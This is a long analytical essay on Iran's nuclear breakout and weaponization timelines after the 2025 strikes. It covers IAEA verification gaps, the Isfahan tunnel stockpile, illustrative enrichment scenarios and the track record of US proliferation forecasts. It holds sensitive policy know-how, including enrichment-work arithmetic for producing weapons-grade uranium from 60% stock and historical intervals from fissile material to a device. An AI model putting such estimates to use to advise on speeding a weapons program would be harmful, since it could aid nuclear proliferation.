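Nobody has said how the added time divides between recovering and enriching the uranium and building the device. Soon after the June 2025 strikes, CSIS estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one weapon in one to three months if it still had access to its whole stock and to stored centrifuges. Adding the three to six months that US intelligence had allowed for weaponization before the strikes gives four to nine months, which only just reaches the bottom of the new American range. The American analysts therefore presumably expect either a slower recovery of the uranium or slower weaponization. If Iran has lost its 20% and 60% uranium, CSIS estimated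 that producing the material alone would take 6 to 12 months, which would bring the total to 9 to 18 months.

Reuters' sources described a broad consensus among US agencies but mentioned some outlying assessments, and the setback could be larger than estimated. The figure is for a bomb, so a missile warhead would presumably take longer.

### How long other countries took

As a historical check on these numbers, the table gives the time between having enough material for a first device and having the device. The dates are approximate, and those for Pakistan are outside estimates.

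| Country | Enough material | First device | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About June 1945 | Tested July 16, 1945 | Weeks |
| Soviet Union | About June 1949 | Tested August 29, 1949 | 2 to 3 months |
| China | After January 1964, when production of weapons-grade uranium began | Tested October 16, 1964 | Less than 9 months |
| South Africa | 1979 | 1979, never tested | Months at most |
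| Pakistan | Mid-1980s | Components by about 1990, tested May 1998 | Unclear, a few years at most |

These countries all took well under three years to get from material to a device, but making a deliverable weapon took longer. China first tested a nuclear warhead on a missile in October 1966, two years after its first explosion. South Africa had a bomb that an aircraft could carry around 1982, about three years after its first device. Those gaps are close to the one to two years that Panetta estimated for putting an Iranian weapon on a delivery vehicle.

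Building a device takes more than a few weeks or months. The laboratory at Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and needed more than two years to prepare the first American test. The Soviet weapons laboratory, founded in 1946, needed more than three, even with detailed information stolen from the Americans. The intervals between obtaining the fissile material and testing a device were short because these countries did most of the work while they were still waiting for it.

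Plants for producing uranium or plutonium take years to build, and most of the other work on a bomb needs no weapons-grade material, so a government in a hurry does both at once. By May 1945 the American uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium, which arrived in July. South Africa had a device without a core in 1977, about two years before it had enough enriched uranium. Pakistan reportedly carried out a full non-nuclear test in 1983. It waited until 1998 to conduct a nuclear test for political reasons, so we can infer little from that delay about how long the engineering takes.

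Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, may be the extreme case of a short timeline. Levite and Dalton write that as early as 1968, US intelligence thought Israel could assemble weapons very quickly by connecting the "last wires".

Whether the two kinds of work overlap changes the arithmetic:

One after the other: total time = material time + weaponization time

In parallel: total time = the longer of the two + the final steps that need the material

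US intelligence estimated that under the 2015 agreement, Iran would need a year to produce the fissile material and another year for weaponization. It assumed Iran could do both at the same time, so a weapon was about one year away rather than two. Even with this overlap, some work remains after the material is ready, because a state can't make a core without it.

By June 2025, building a device would have taken Iran longer than producing the weapons-grade uranium for it. Since the strikes, the uranium may again take longer, because much of Iran's stock is probably in tunnels and its known enrichment plants are wrecked. Iran could use that time for design and non-nuclear testing, some of which AI might speed up. If it finished that work before it had weapons-grade uranium, weaponization might add only weeks, instead of the months in most published estimates. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear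 bomb* (Stephen N R, mid-November 2026) reports no verified evidence that Iran has used the absence of inspectors to move toward a bomb.

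## What the IAEA can say about Iran without inspections

The IAEA does not publish breakout times. In reports to its Board of Governors, it gives quantities of nuclear material, lists what inspectors could and could not check, and judges whether Iran is meeting its legal obligations. Governments and outside analysts calculate breakout times by combining those quantities with assumptions about centrifuges and waste. For instance, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Faragasso and Stricker, 2024) uses the agency's quantities from August 2024 to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium Iran could make. Grossi, the agency's director general, comes closest to an estimate of his own when he tells interviewers that Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium could supply as many as ten bombs, but that figure does not include how long it would take to make them.

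Since June 2025 the agency has had no current quantities to report, so everyone who estimates Iran's breakout time is working from old ones.

### How the agency keeps track of material

Continuity of knowledge is the IAEA's unbroken record of a state's nuclear material and equipment. It starts with the state declaring how much uranium each plant holds, the uranium's form and enrichment, and the plant's design. Inspectors then visit and take measurements. Once they have measured a container, they can seal it, and on the next visit they need only check that nobody has broken the seal. In 2021, the IAEA checked about 27,900 seals worldwide with a core group of about 275 inspectors.

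Cameras and automatic instruments cover the times when no inspector is present and the places no inspector can go. Whitlock gives the example of a Canadian reactor type that refuels while it is running. Monitors built into the plant count the fuel as it leaves the core, so the agency can follow it to the storage pool through areas that people can't enter.

Between visits, the agency relies on the book inventory, which is the last physical count plus any changes the state has reported since. The IAEA's safeguards glossary notes that a statement of this inventory does not imply that anyone has verified it. The longer the interval between visits, the more the agency relies on the state's reports. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, so inspectors should check such material about monthly.

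Inspectors who return after a long gap can weigh the material they find, but they can't observe what happened while they were away. Suppose the book inventory for a bombed site is 400 kg and they find 300 kg. The missing 100 kg might have leaked or burned in the attack, or it might have been moved to another building and enriched further. The state can offer its own records as an explanation, but the inspectors are there to check those records. An intact seal shows that nothing was removed from its container. Inspectors have no comparable check on a workshop that has made centrifuge parts unobserved for years, because the parts are gone and only the workshop's owner knows how many there were.

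In September 2025, the IAEA wrote that its loss of continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it "will not be able to restore" the record for centrifuges and their main components. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) reproduces the wording.

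### How the record in Iran broke

Iran cut back the agency's access in stages, and the centrifuge record broke more than four years before the uranium record did.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places beyond the declared nuclear sites. Since then Iran has not updated its declarations under the protocol, and inspectors have not been able to make such visits. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Also in February 2021, Iran stopped following a rule that requires it to send design information as soon as it decides to build a new nuclear facility. It instead applies an older rule, under which the information is normally due 180 days before nuclear material arrives.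 In September 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker warned in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors were becoming less able to detect Iran moving assets to undeclared sites.

In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras the IAEA had installed to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras were the last independent means of recording what the centrifuge workshops produced.

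The agency continued to inspect uranium after both steps. Until the bombing, Murphy writes, it had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel attacked the next day, and the agency canceled the visit. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

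### What the agency has reported since June 2025

| Report | Where inspectors had been | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2025 | Bushehr power plant, from late August | Continuity of knowledge lost for enriched uranium |
| November 12, 2025 | 7 of the 13 undamaged facilities | Iran had taken no steps to carry out a September deal on access |
| February 27, 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the strikes | Regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels |
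| June 4, 2026 | Bushehr only, after February 28 | Further damage from the second war |
| September 2026 | Nowhere | No inspections at all in the reporting period |
| November 13, 2026 | Bushehr only, September 12 to 15 | Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack |

The deal in the second row is the Cairo agreement, which Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed on September 9, 2025. It set out procedures for inspecting every declared facility, including the bombed ones. On November 20 the Board of Governors passed a resolution demanding information on the uranium, and Iran terminated the agreement the same day. Araghchi said the resolution had "disrupted the process", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. For a few months inspectors could still visit sites that had not been attacked, but the second war ended most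 of those visits. The entry for September 2026 comes from *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), delivered at the board's meeting that month.

The IAEA's central finding in both its February and June 2026 reports was that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. In the summary of the February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency wrote that it could not verify the size of the stockpile "at the affected facilities". It changed the wording slightly in the June summary, dropping that qualification.

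The IAEA can't rule out that Iran has diverted uranium, though it has not found that Iran did so. This weaker finding still has legal consequences, because Iran is obliged to let inspectors check. AFP (2026) reported that the agency's board voted on September 9, 2026, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

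In its latest report, from November, the agency said it "does not know" exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) has the same plant in its headline, though the agency had already called the lack of access to it "a matter of increasing concern" in February. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats to attack its nuclear facilities. A few days later, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently, Stephen N R reported. Grossi has maintained since February that Iran cannot make its safeguards obligations conditional on the removal of threats.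 Four Western governments told the board in November that no technical obstacle to access remained.

Iran's objection makes some strategic sense, whether or not it is legally valid. Inspectors who located the uranium would report to a board on which the United States sits, and Washington is offering up to $20 million for information on the program. Iran told board members that it had no "solid guarantee" against the use of such information for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran would have reason to keep the location secret whether or not it planned to build a weapon, so its refusal is weak evidence either way.

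### Where the 440.9 kg comes from

The figure in nearly every account of Iran's stockpile, 440.9 kg, is the IAEA's estimate for a single day, June 13, 2025. The agency combined what Iran had told it up to June 12, its own earlier checks, and an estimate of what the plants had probably produced since, based on their past operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total, leaving 8 kg, or less than 2%, unverified.

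The number is very reliable for the day it describes, but news reports often present it as current. Liechtenstein, for example, writes that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of this size, while the agency says only that Iran "had accumulated" that much by the time of the attacks. Some of the uranium may have been lost in the bombing, and Iran may since have moved or enriched some of it. The figure is given to four digits, though nobody outside Iran has measured the stockpile for almost eighteen months. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) includes both the old figure and the agency's statement that it has no current one.

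### The tunnels at Isfahan

Outsiders' beliefs about the uranium's location mostly concern a tunnel complex in a mountain beside the Isfahan nuclear site. The IAEA states as fact that Iran stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60% there. The relevant parts of the tunnels belonged to four declared facilities, so the storage was not secret. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran told the IAEA while building the complex two decades ago that it might keep nuclear material there in case of military strikes.

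Satellite images from Airbus show a truck taking 18 blue containers into one of the tunnels before the June 2025 war. The agency believes the containers held highly enriched uranium, according to a summary by Particle News (2026) of an interview Grossi gave in April 2026. Grossi's best estimate was that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was still at Isfahan, and about 200 kg of the 60% material was thought to be there. Those statements don't quite agree, since 200 kg is less than half of 440.9 kg. The rest may be elsewhere at Isfahan or at another site, and Grossi may have meant "most" loosely.

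American strikes destroyed the complex's three tunnel entrances in June 2025, and by September Iran had regained access to at least one. On February 6, 2026, the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, and asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day that the complex had come under illegal attack, and did not let inspectors in. Vehicles at a tunnel entrance could be there to remove uranium, bring more in, or carry out repairs or reinforcement. The agency has also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow but can't confirm its purpose. At Natanz, an image from January 30, 2026, shows a new roof over a wrecked building, and the agency can't determine from satellite photographs what is happening underneath.

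The agency has put much less of this in its formal reports than Grossi has said in interviews. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) criticizes that, along with the agency's silence on other places where uranium may be buried. It names Fordow, Pickaxe Mountain (a deeply buried complex near Natanz), and a tunnel built at Natanz in 2007. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, lists Pickaxe Mountain as one of two key sites that the attackers did not strike in June 2025. The evidence for Isfahan is the best available for any site, but it is much stronger on where the uranium was in mid-2025 than on where it is now.

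### Estimating a breakout with the main inputs missing

Anyone calculating Iran's breakout time now has to guess how much uranium Iran can access, how many centrifuges still work, and how long it would take to bring the two together. In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security omitted a breakout estimate from its analysis for the first time in over 15 years, because an estimate would have required "unsubstantiated speculation" about surviving centrifuges and available uranium.

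A rough calculation still shows how much depends on the guesses. Lincy and Milhollin put the pre-war capacity of Natanz and Fordow at about 130 units of enrichment work a day. Scaled up to the IAEA's significant quantity, their figures imply that producing one weapon's worth from 42 kg of 60% uranium takes about 120 units. The table applies those figures to two cases in which Iran can reach some of its 60% stock, and uses the CSIS estimate from 2025 for a third case in which it can't. The shares of surviving capacity and the recovery times are illustrative assumptions.

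| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium within reach | 200 kg | 100 kg | None, and no 20% uranium either |
| Enough for | 4 weapons | 2 weapons | None without starting from 5% or less |
| Enrichment capacity, as a share of pre-war | 10% | 2% | Unknown |
| Recovery and set-up | 1 month | 4 months | Included below |
| Enrichment for the first weapon | 9 days | 6 to 7 weeks | Included below |
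| Total time to material for one weapon | About 6 weeks | 5 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months, longer if few centrifuges survive |

The longest of these times is about eight times the shortest, and nothing the agency has published since June 2025 rules out either. Before the strikes, US intelligence estimated that building a device would take three to six months. Adding that to these times, assuming no overlap, gives a total of between about four months and a year and a half. The latest public US estimate for a bomb, nine months to a year, is within that range. American analysts presumably have intelligence that narrows the range, but outsiders can't check their assumptions.

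A government trying to keep Iran from getting a weapon should care more about a few hundred kilograms of 60% uranium in a tunnel than about how many centrifuges are in storage. Cutting the surviving capacity from 10% to 2% adds about five weeks to the enrichment if Iran starts from 60% material, but would add more than four years if it started from natural uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that Iran could use 60% uranium in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. In that case surviving centrifuges would hardly matter, though Iran would still have to build the device.

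This uncertainty also limits what outsiders could observe about AI's effect on the timeline. Suppose AI tools helped Iranian engineers plan the recovery and set-up in the middle case, cutting those four months to three. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing the missing month, let alone attributing it to AI, because the fast and middle cases differ by more than four months and outsiders don't know which is closer to the truth.

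### Is Iran closer to a weapon or further away?

The case that Iran has been set back rests on physical damage. By the Institute for Science and International Security's count, the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. They also destroyed its ability to make more and to produce the uranium gas that centrifuges process. The institute concluded that, for the first time in over 15 years, Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants. In the second war, attackers hit a known centrifuge workshop at Karaj again, along with entrance buildings at Natanz and a plant that makes uranium concentrate. Iranian officials say the country is no longer enriching.

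The opposing case starts with the 60% uranium, most of which the IAEA and Western governments believe is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges its workshops made after February 2021, or how many remain after 22,000 were destroyed. The new Isfahan plant could be anything from an empty hall to a working facility. In September 2025 the institute thought it was inside the tunnel complex, probably without centrifuges and not ready to operate, but that judgment is more than a year old. Some Iranian figures are also talking more openly about higher enrichment. Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official, said in November 2026 that Iran might go to 90% for "propulsion systems", though he was not announcing a decision.

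The set-back reading is stronger on the time needed. According to the *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) from JINSA, an advocacy think tank in Washington, Iran needed about a week before the strikes to produce material for its first weapon, and less than a month to convert its whole 60% stock to weapons grade. Even the fast case in the table is several times longer than a week. To be closer now than in June 2025, Iran would need a working enrichment plant that no government has publicly identified, or would need to have already done much of the remaining work. Either is possible, but there is no verified evidence of either.

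Any such estimate is now much less certain, though. In early June 2025, analysts could misjudge how Iran's centrifuges would perform, but they knew roughly how much uranium it had. Now they could be wrong about both, and about whether Iran has already begun a breakout. People who accept the damage reports can still think the situation is more dangerous than before the strikes, because a breakout that took a week under inspection may have been easier to deter than one that takes several months out of inspectors' sight.

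If Iran let inspectors into the Isfahan tunnels, they could check the seals and count and weigh the containers, which might remove much of the uncertainty about the uranium. The agency would still be uncertain about centrifuges, because it would have to rely on Iran's own account of more than five years of production and whatever other evidence it could find.

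## How well intelligence agencies have forecast nuclear weapons programs

Since 1946, American intelligence agencies have estimated how soon other countries could build nuclear weapons, and historians can now compare many of those estimates with what happened. The agencies were answering three easily confused questions: whether a country has a weapons program, when it could have a weapon, and whether its leaders will choose to build one. They have usually known which countries to watch but have often been wrong by years about dates, and in the early Cold War they greatly overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb.

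### When a state could have a weapon

In 1946 US analysts predicted that the Soviet Union could have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated that forecast in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The table compares this and other early estimates with the outcomes, using dates from *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts written for Brookings.

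| Country | Year of estimate | Predicted first test | Actual first test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1948 and 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Nearly 4 years too late |
| China | 1957 | After 1967 | October 1964 | About 3 years too late, or more |
| China | 1960 | 1962 to 1964 | October 1964 | None |
| China | 1962 | Possibly several years after 1963 | October 1964 | Probably too late |
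| China | 1963 | 1963 to 1964 | October 1964 | None |
| India | 1963 | 1967 to 1968 | May 1974 | 6 to 7 years too early |
| India | 1966 | 1967 | May 1974 | About 7 years too early |

The agencies forecast the Soviet bomb more accurately than some of the people they worked for. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would "never" match the American achievement, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Houghton later argued in a book that the agencies erred because their effort against the Soviet Union was not centralized, according to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*. Groves's wartime effort to watch the German nuclear program had been centralized, and it correctly concluded that the Germans were far behind. Analysts also did not know how much help the Soviet project was getting.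 Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed it American bomb secrets, confessed only in January 1950.

The forecasts for China improved, but partly by luck. In 1962 analysts moved their forecast date later because the Soviet Union had cut its aid and China seemed to have technical problems. A year later they warned that a test might be close. They expected a plutonium device and thought China would not have highly enriched uranium until 1966 at the earliest, and more likely 1968 or 1969. They had the right year, but the device China tested in 1964 used highly enriched uranium.

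Politics probably delayed India's first test more than engineering did. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, calculated in 1962 that India would be able to build a bomb by 1963 to 1965, and they noted that Indian opinion was hostile to having one. If Beaton and Maddox were right about the capability, most of the six- or seven-year error in American forecasts came from assuming that India would test about as soon as it could.

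A long-range forecast can be more accurate than a short-range one, as with North Korea's missile program. In 2001, analysts working for the Pentagon predicted that Iran, Iraq and North Korea could have missiles able to reach the United States in 10 to 15 years. North Korea first tested one in July 2017, roughly on schedule, though Iraq and Iran never did. Yet Alex Bollfrass, a researcher on nuclear intelligence, writes in Good Authority that President Trump had reportedly heard he would have at least four years to slow or stop the North Korean program.

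Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so every forecast that it would have one by now has failed. In 1992 Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament, said Iran was three to five years from a weapon. In 1995 American and Israeli officials estimated about five years. A US estimate in 2005 put the date in the early or middle 2010s. Forecasts of Iran's ability to make a weapon were more accurate. In 2007 US agencies judged that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, and by 2013 Iran was two to three months from doing so.

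### Whether a program exists

Iraq is the best-known case because the agencies first underestimated its nuclear program and later overestimated it. Before the Gulf War of 1991 they knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but inspectors afterward found a much bigger secret program than the agencies had described. Part of it relied on an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few analysts were looking for. In October 2002 most US agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the program and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear capability since 1991.

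Because analysts had missed Iraq's hidden nuclear program in 1991, they were reluctant to treat an absence of evidence as reassuring in 2002, when the program no longer existed.

The agencies have also been late to notice real programs. In January 1961 a US government post-mortem examined why they had failed to detect Israel's weapons program in time. American analysts had seen a large building in satellite images of Syria but did not identify it as a reactor until Israel shared photographs of the inside in 2007. Israel bombed the building that September. US officials later said they had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had not found the plant Syria would have needed to separate plutonium.

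Intelligence agencies did better with Libya. Intelligence on the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan exposed Libya's purchases, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. Inspectors then found much of the equipment still in its packing.

US agencies thought in the 1990s that North Korea could make a small number of plutonium bombs, and in 2002 they added that it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argued in 2010 that the uranium claim looked dubious and had followed the hardening of American policy. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The agencies may have exaggerated the program's progress in 2002, but they were right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment.

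In a November 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies reversed their earlier judgments on Iran and concluded with high confidence that it had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. The American Interest's *It's Complicated* ranks this estimate with the 2002 one on Iraq among the most controversial in the history of US intelligence. Much of the dispute was about the definition of a weapons program, which the agencies took to include warhead work and secret enrichment but not the enrichment Iran had declared. The finding has held up well. In 2015 the IAEA also dated the end of Iran's coordinated effort to 2003.

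Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the assessments from 2025 and 2026, including the conflicting American and Israeli judgments on whether Iran was already working on a weapon. The strikes of June 2025 changed whatever Iran was doing, and the inspectors who might have settled the question left. The latest American estimate, that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, is also hard to test. If Iran has no bomb after a year, it could be because the estimate was wrong, Iran never tried, or the war prevented it.

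### Whether leaders will choose to build one

The largest forecasting errors have been about whether states would choose to build nuclear weapons. In February 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and perhaps many more later, because the cost of producing them would fall by a factor of two to five. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them within ten years. India took about fifteen months longer, South Africa built its first device in 1979, and the other four never built one. A month later, Kennedy spoke publicly of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but there are only nine today.

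Independent experts were usually more pessimistic than the agencies. In 1966 Beaton, who had been fairly optimistic four years earlier, thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. By Yusuf's count, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009 if every country that was ever a leading suspect had acquired nuclear weapons.

India's 1974 test prompted the CIA to list ten more countries with the potential and incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only three countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then, as Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out. Of these, Pakistan and South Africa were on the CIA's list but North Korea was not.

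Yusuf also found no one who forecast that India would declare itself a nuclear power in 1998, although the choice was openly under discussion and India had hinted at its capability for years.

### What the systematic studies found

Famous cases are a poor basis for judging forecasters. Friedman (2025) observes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that if a general predicts a 70% chance of victory and then loses, we can't tell whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many 70% predictions and check whether about 70% of them came true. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies do not do this systematically. Senior readers also tend to judge all estimates by the two or three that mattered to them, according to an article in the CIA's own journal.

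Academics have tried to fill the gap, but their results seem to conflict. *Misestimation* (2014), by Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch puts the number of overestimates at nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

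Bollfrass compared American, British, and East and West German intelligence on Cold War nuclear programs. By his calculations, US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) looks only at intentions. It covers close to 200 testable judgments that US intelligence agencies made between 1957 and 1966 about whether foreign countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, usually within ten years. Close to 80% were correct. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, the agencies' accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, and was 89% in a similar estimate from 1974.

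| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| Correct if analysts had always predicted no proliferation | 58% | 64% |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 13 |
| How often events the analysts called certain came true | 43% | 94% |

The third row and the error counts follow from Miller's accuracy rates and sample sizes. In the late 1950s the agencies would have done better by predicting restraint every time. From 1960 on they clearly beat that rule, and their remaining errors were slightly more often missed programs than false alarms.

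Miller attributes the improvement in forecasts to learning from early failures. The improvement was greatest for countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets in 1958. It came before the main nonproliferation treaties, so they do not explain it, and neither do new spy satellites, which concentrated on other countries. These numbers slightly overstate the agencies' accuracy, because Miller had to leave out about a fifth of their judgments as too vague to test.

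The studies conflict mostly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount gave one verdict per country, and only for countries that probably had a program. Bollfrass graded many individual estimates, and a forecaster can be right very often about countries where little is happening while still misjudging the progress of the few that matter. The late-1950s false alarms in Miller's sample concern countries such as Belgium, Canada and Italy that never sought a bomb of their own. It is less clear whether agencies more often overestimate or underestimate programs. North Korea's centrifuge hall casts doubt on one of Montgomery's nine overestimates, and Miller's data from the 1960s support Bollfrass's finding that underestimates became the more common mistake, though by far less than ten to one.

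Strategic intelligence forecasts can be accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, tested more than 1,500 forecasts that one assessment unit made over about six years. The unit's probabilities were quite close to how often the events happened. But those forecasters had many ordinary questions to practice on, whereas a country's first nuclear weapon is a rare event.

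### Why the forecasts go wrong

Worst-case reasoning pushes analysts to overestimate threats. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Cold War analysts thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying some unnecessary insurance. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961, but it had four. An overestimate does more harm than they assumed when a government attacks because of it, as the United States did in Iraq.

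Another error is mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that a foreign government will behave as their own would. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that American analysts repeatedly attributed their own preferences to Soviet leaders. Mirror-imaging can also distort technical judgments. Levite and Dalton note that the experts who assess a threshold program usually come from established nuclear states and rely on their own countries' experience, which may be decades old and reflect different priorities. A state that cares less about reliability could move faster than these experts expect. The surprise at China's use of uranium in its first test may be an example of mirror-imaging, since all four earlier nuclear powers had used plutonium in theirs.

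Most of the false alarms about Europe and Japan came from assuming that countries able to build the bomb would want to. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to build the bomb once it could. That was nearly true at the time, but he was generalizing from a handful of countries. Canada, which Beaton and Maddox judged had been able to build one since 1957, had chosen not to. Yusuf thinks forecasts stayed so pessimistic until the end of the Cold War partly because forecasters failed to separate what countries could do from what they wanted to do.

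Analysts can also overestimate a program by focusing on its equipment and plans and overlooking how badly it is run. The political scientist Jacques Hymans mainly attributes the failure of so many programs to poor management. Even good sources inside a program may not help. Levite and Dalton write that Iraqi nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible, so a spy who obtained those promises would have passed on a false schedule.

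The studies disagree about how much politics distorted the forecasts. Montgomery and Mount conclude that existing policy was the main source of distortion, and Montgomery's chief recommendation is to separate intelligence work from policymaking. Yusuf found no case of agencies tailoring forecasts to suit an administration. But he relied mostly on Cold War documents, because few later estimates were public, so he was unlikely to see the pattern that Montgomery describes in the 2000s. Pelopidas (2011) suggests in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts and officials share a view of nuclear history in which weapons naturally spread, and that this view shapes what they think could happen next. Analysts who hold it would tend toward alarm even without political pressure.

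In Bollfrass's data, intelligence estimates were less accurate for large, complex programs and for those that relied on imports, and more accurate where the IAEA had stronger inspection rights. Iran's program is large and complex, and inspectors can no longer see most of it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of proliferation can turn out wrong because governments acted on it. After India's 1974 test, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies, the Soviet Union restrained its own allies, and exporting countries agreed on controls for sensitive nuclear equipment. American pressure helped end weapons efforts in South Korea and Taiwan, both of which were on the CIA's list of ten countries. Counting those two as false alarms would penalize analysts for useful warnings.

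The defense is sound where a program existed and outside pressure demonstrably stopped it. It doesn't cover Belgium or the Netherlands, which had no program to stop, or Iraq in 2002. It also requires governments to have had some leverage. Once the programs of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan were fully under way, policymakers concluded they had no strong means of blocking them, according to a CIA article on the role of intelligence. Outside pressure delayed Iran's program, but its leaders may also have held back by choice, and no one can say how much each contributed to the delay.

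In his foreword to Levite and Dalton's paper, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, calls the American record "reassuringly good" in most cases. He names Iraq as a failure of intelligence and North Korea as a failure of policy. He is judging an institution he helped to run, and he assesses analysts and policymakers together, but on those terms he is mostly right. Every country that has built the bomb was suspected beforehand, and surprises as complete as Iraq in 1991 have been rare. The record is much less reassuring on timing, which is the subject of breakout and weaponization estimates.

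### Adjusting an estimate for AI

Even estimates made a few years ahead have missed by three to seven years, so an estimate's error may be larger than the adjustment a forecaster makes for AI. Today's estimates for Iran should have smaller errors because they cover a much shorter period and draw on far more knowledge of the program, but subtracting a month or two for AI would still give a false impression of precision. It makes more sense to widen the range, mainly at the short end.

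Many published timelines for Iran are minimums. Suppose a device would take six months if nothing went wrong and twelve months with ordinary delays. If AI helped engineers avoid half of those delays, the likely time would fall to nine months, but the minimum would stay at six. An analyst who cut the six-month figure by a quarter would be counting the same benefit twice, because that figure already assumes no delays. The minimum falls only if AI shortens work that has to be done even when everything goes well.

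McNamara reasoned in his memo that falling costs would lead many more countries to build nuclear weapons. His memo is a warning against predicting more nuclear states because of AI. AI may well make some of the work cheaper and quicker, but that affects what a state could do once it has decided to build a weapon. Whether it decides to build one depends more on its enemies, allies and domestic politics, and forecasters need separate evidence about those.

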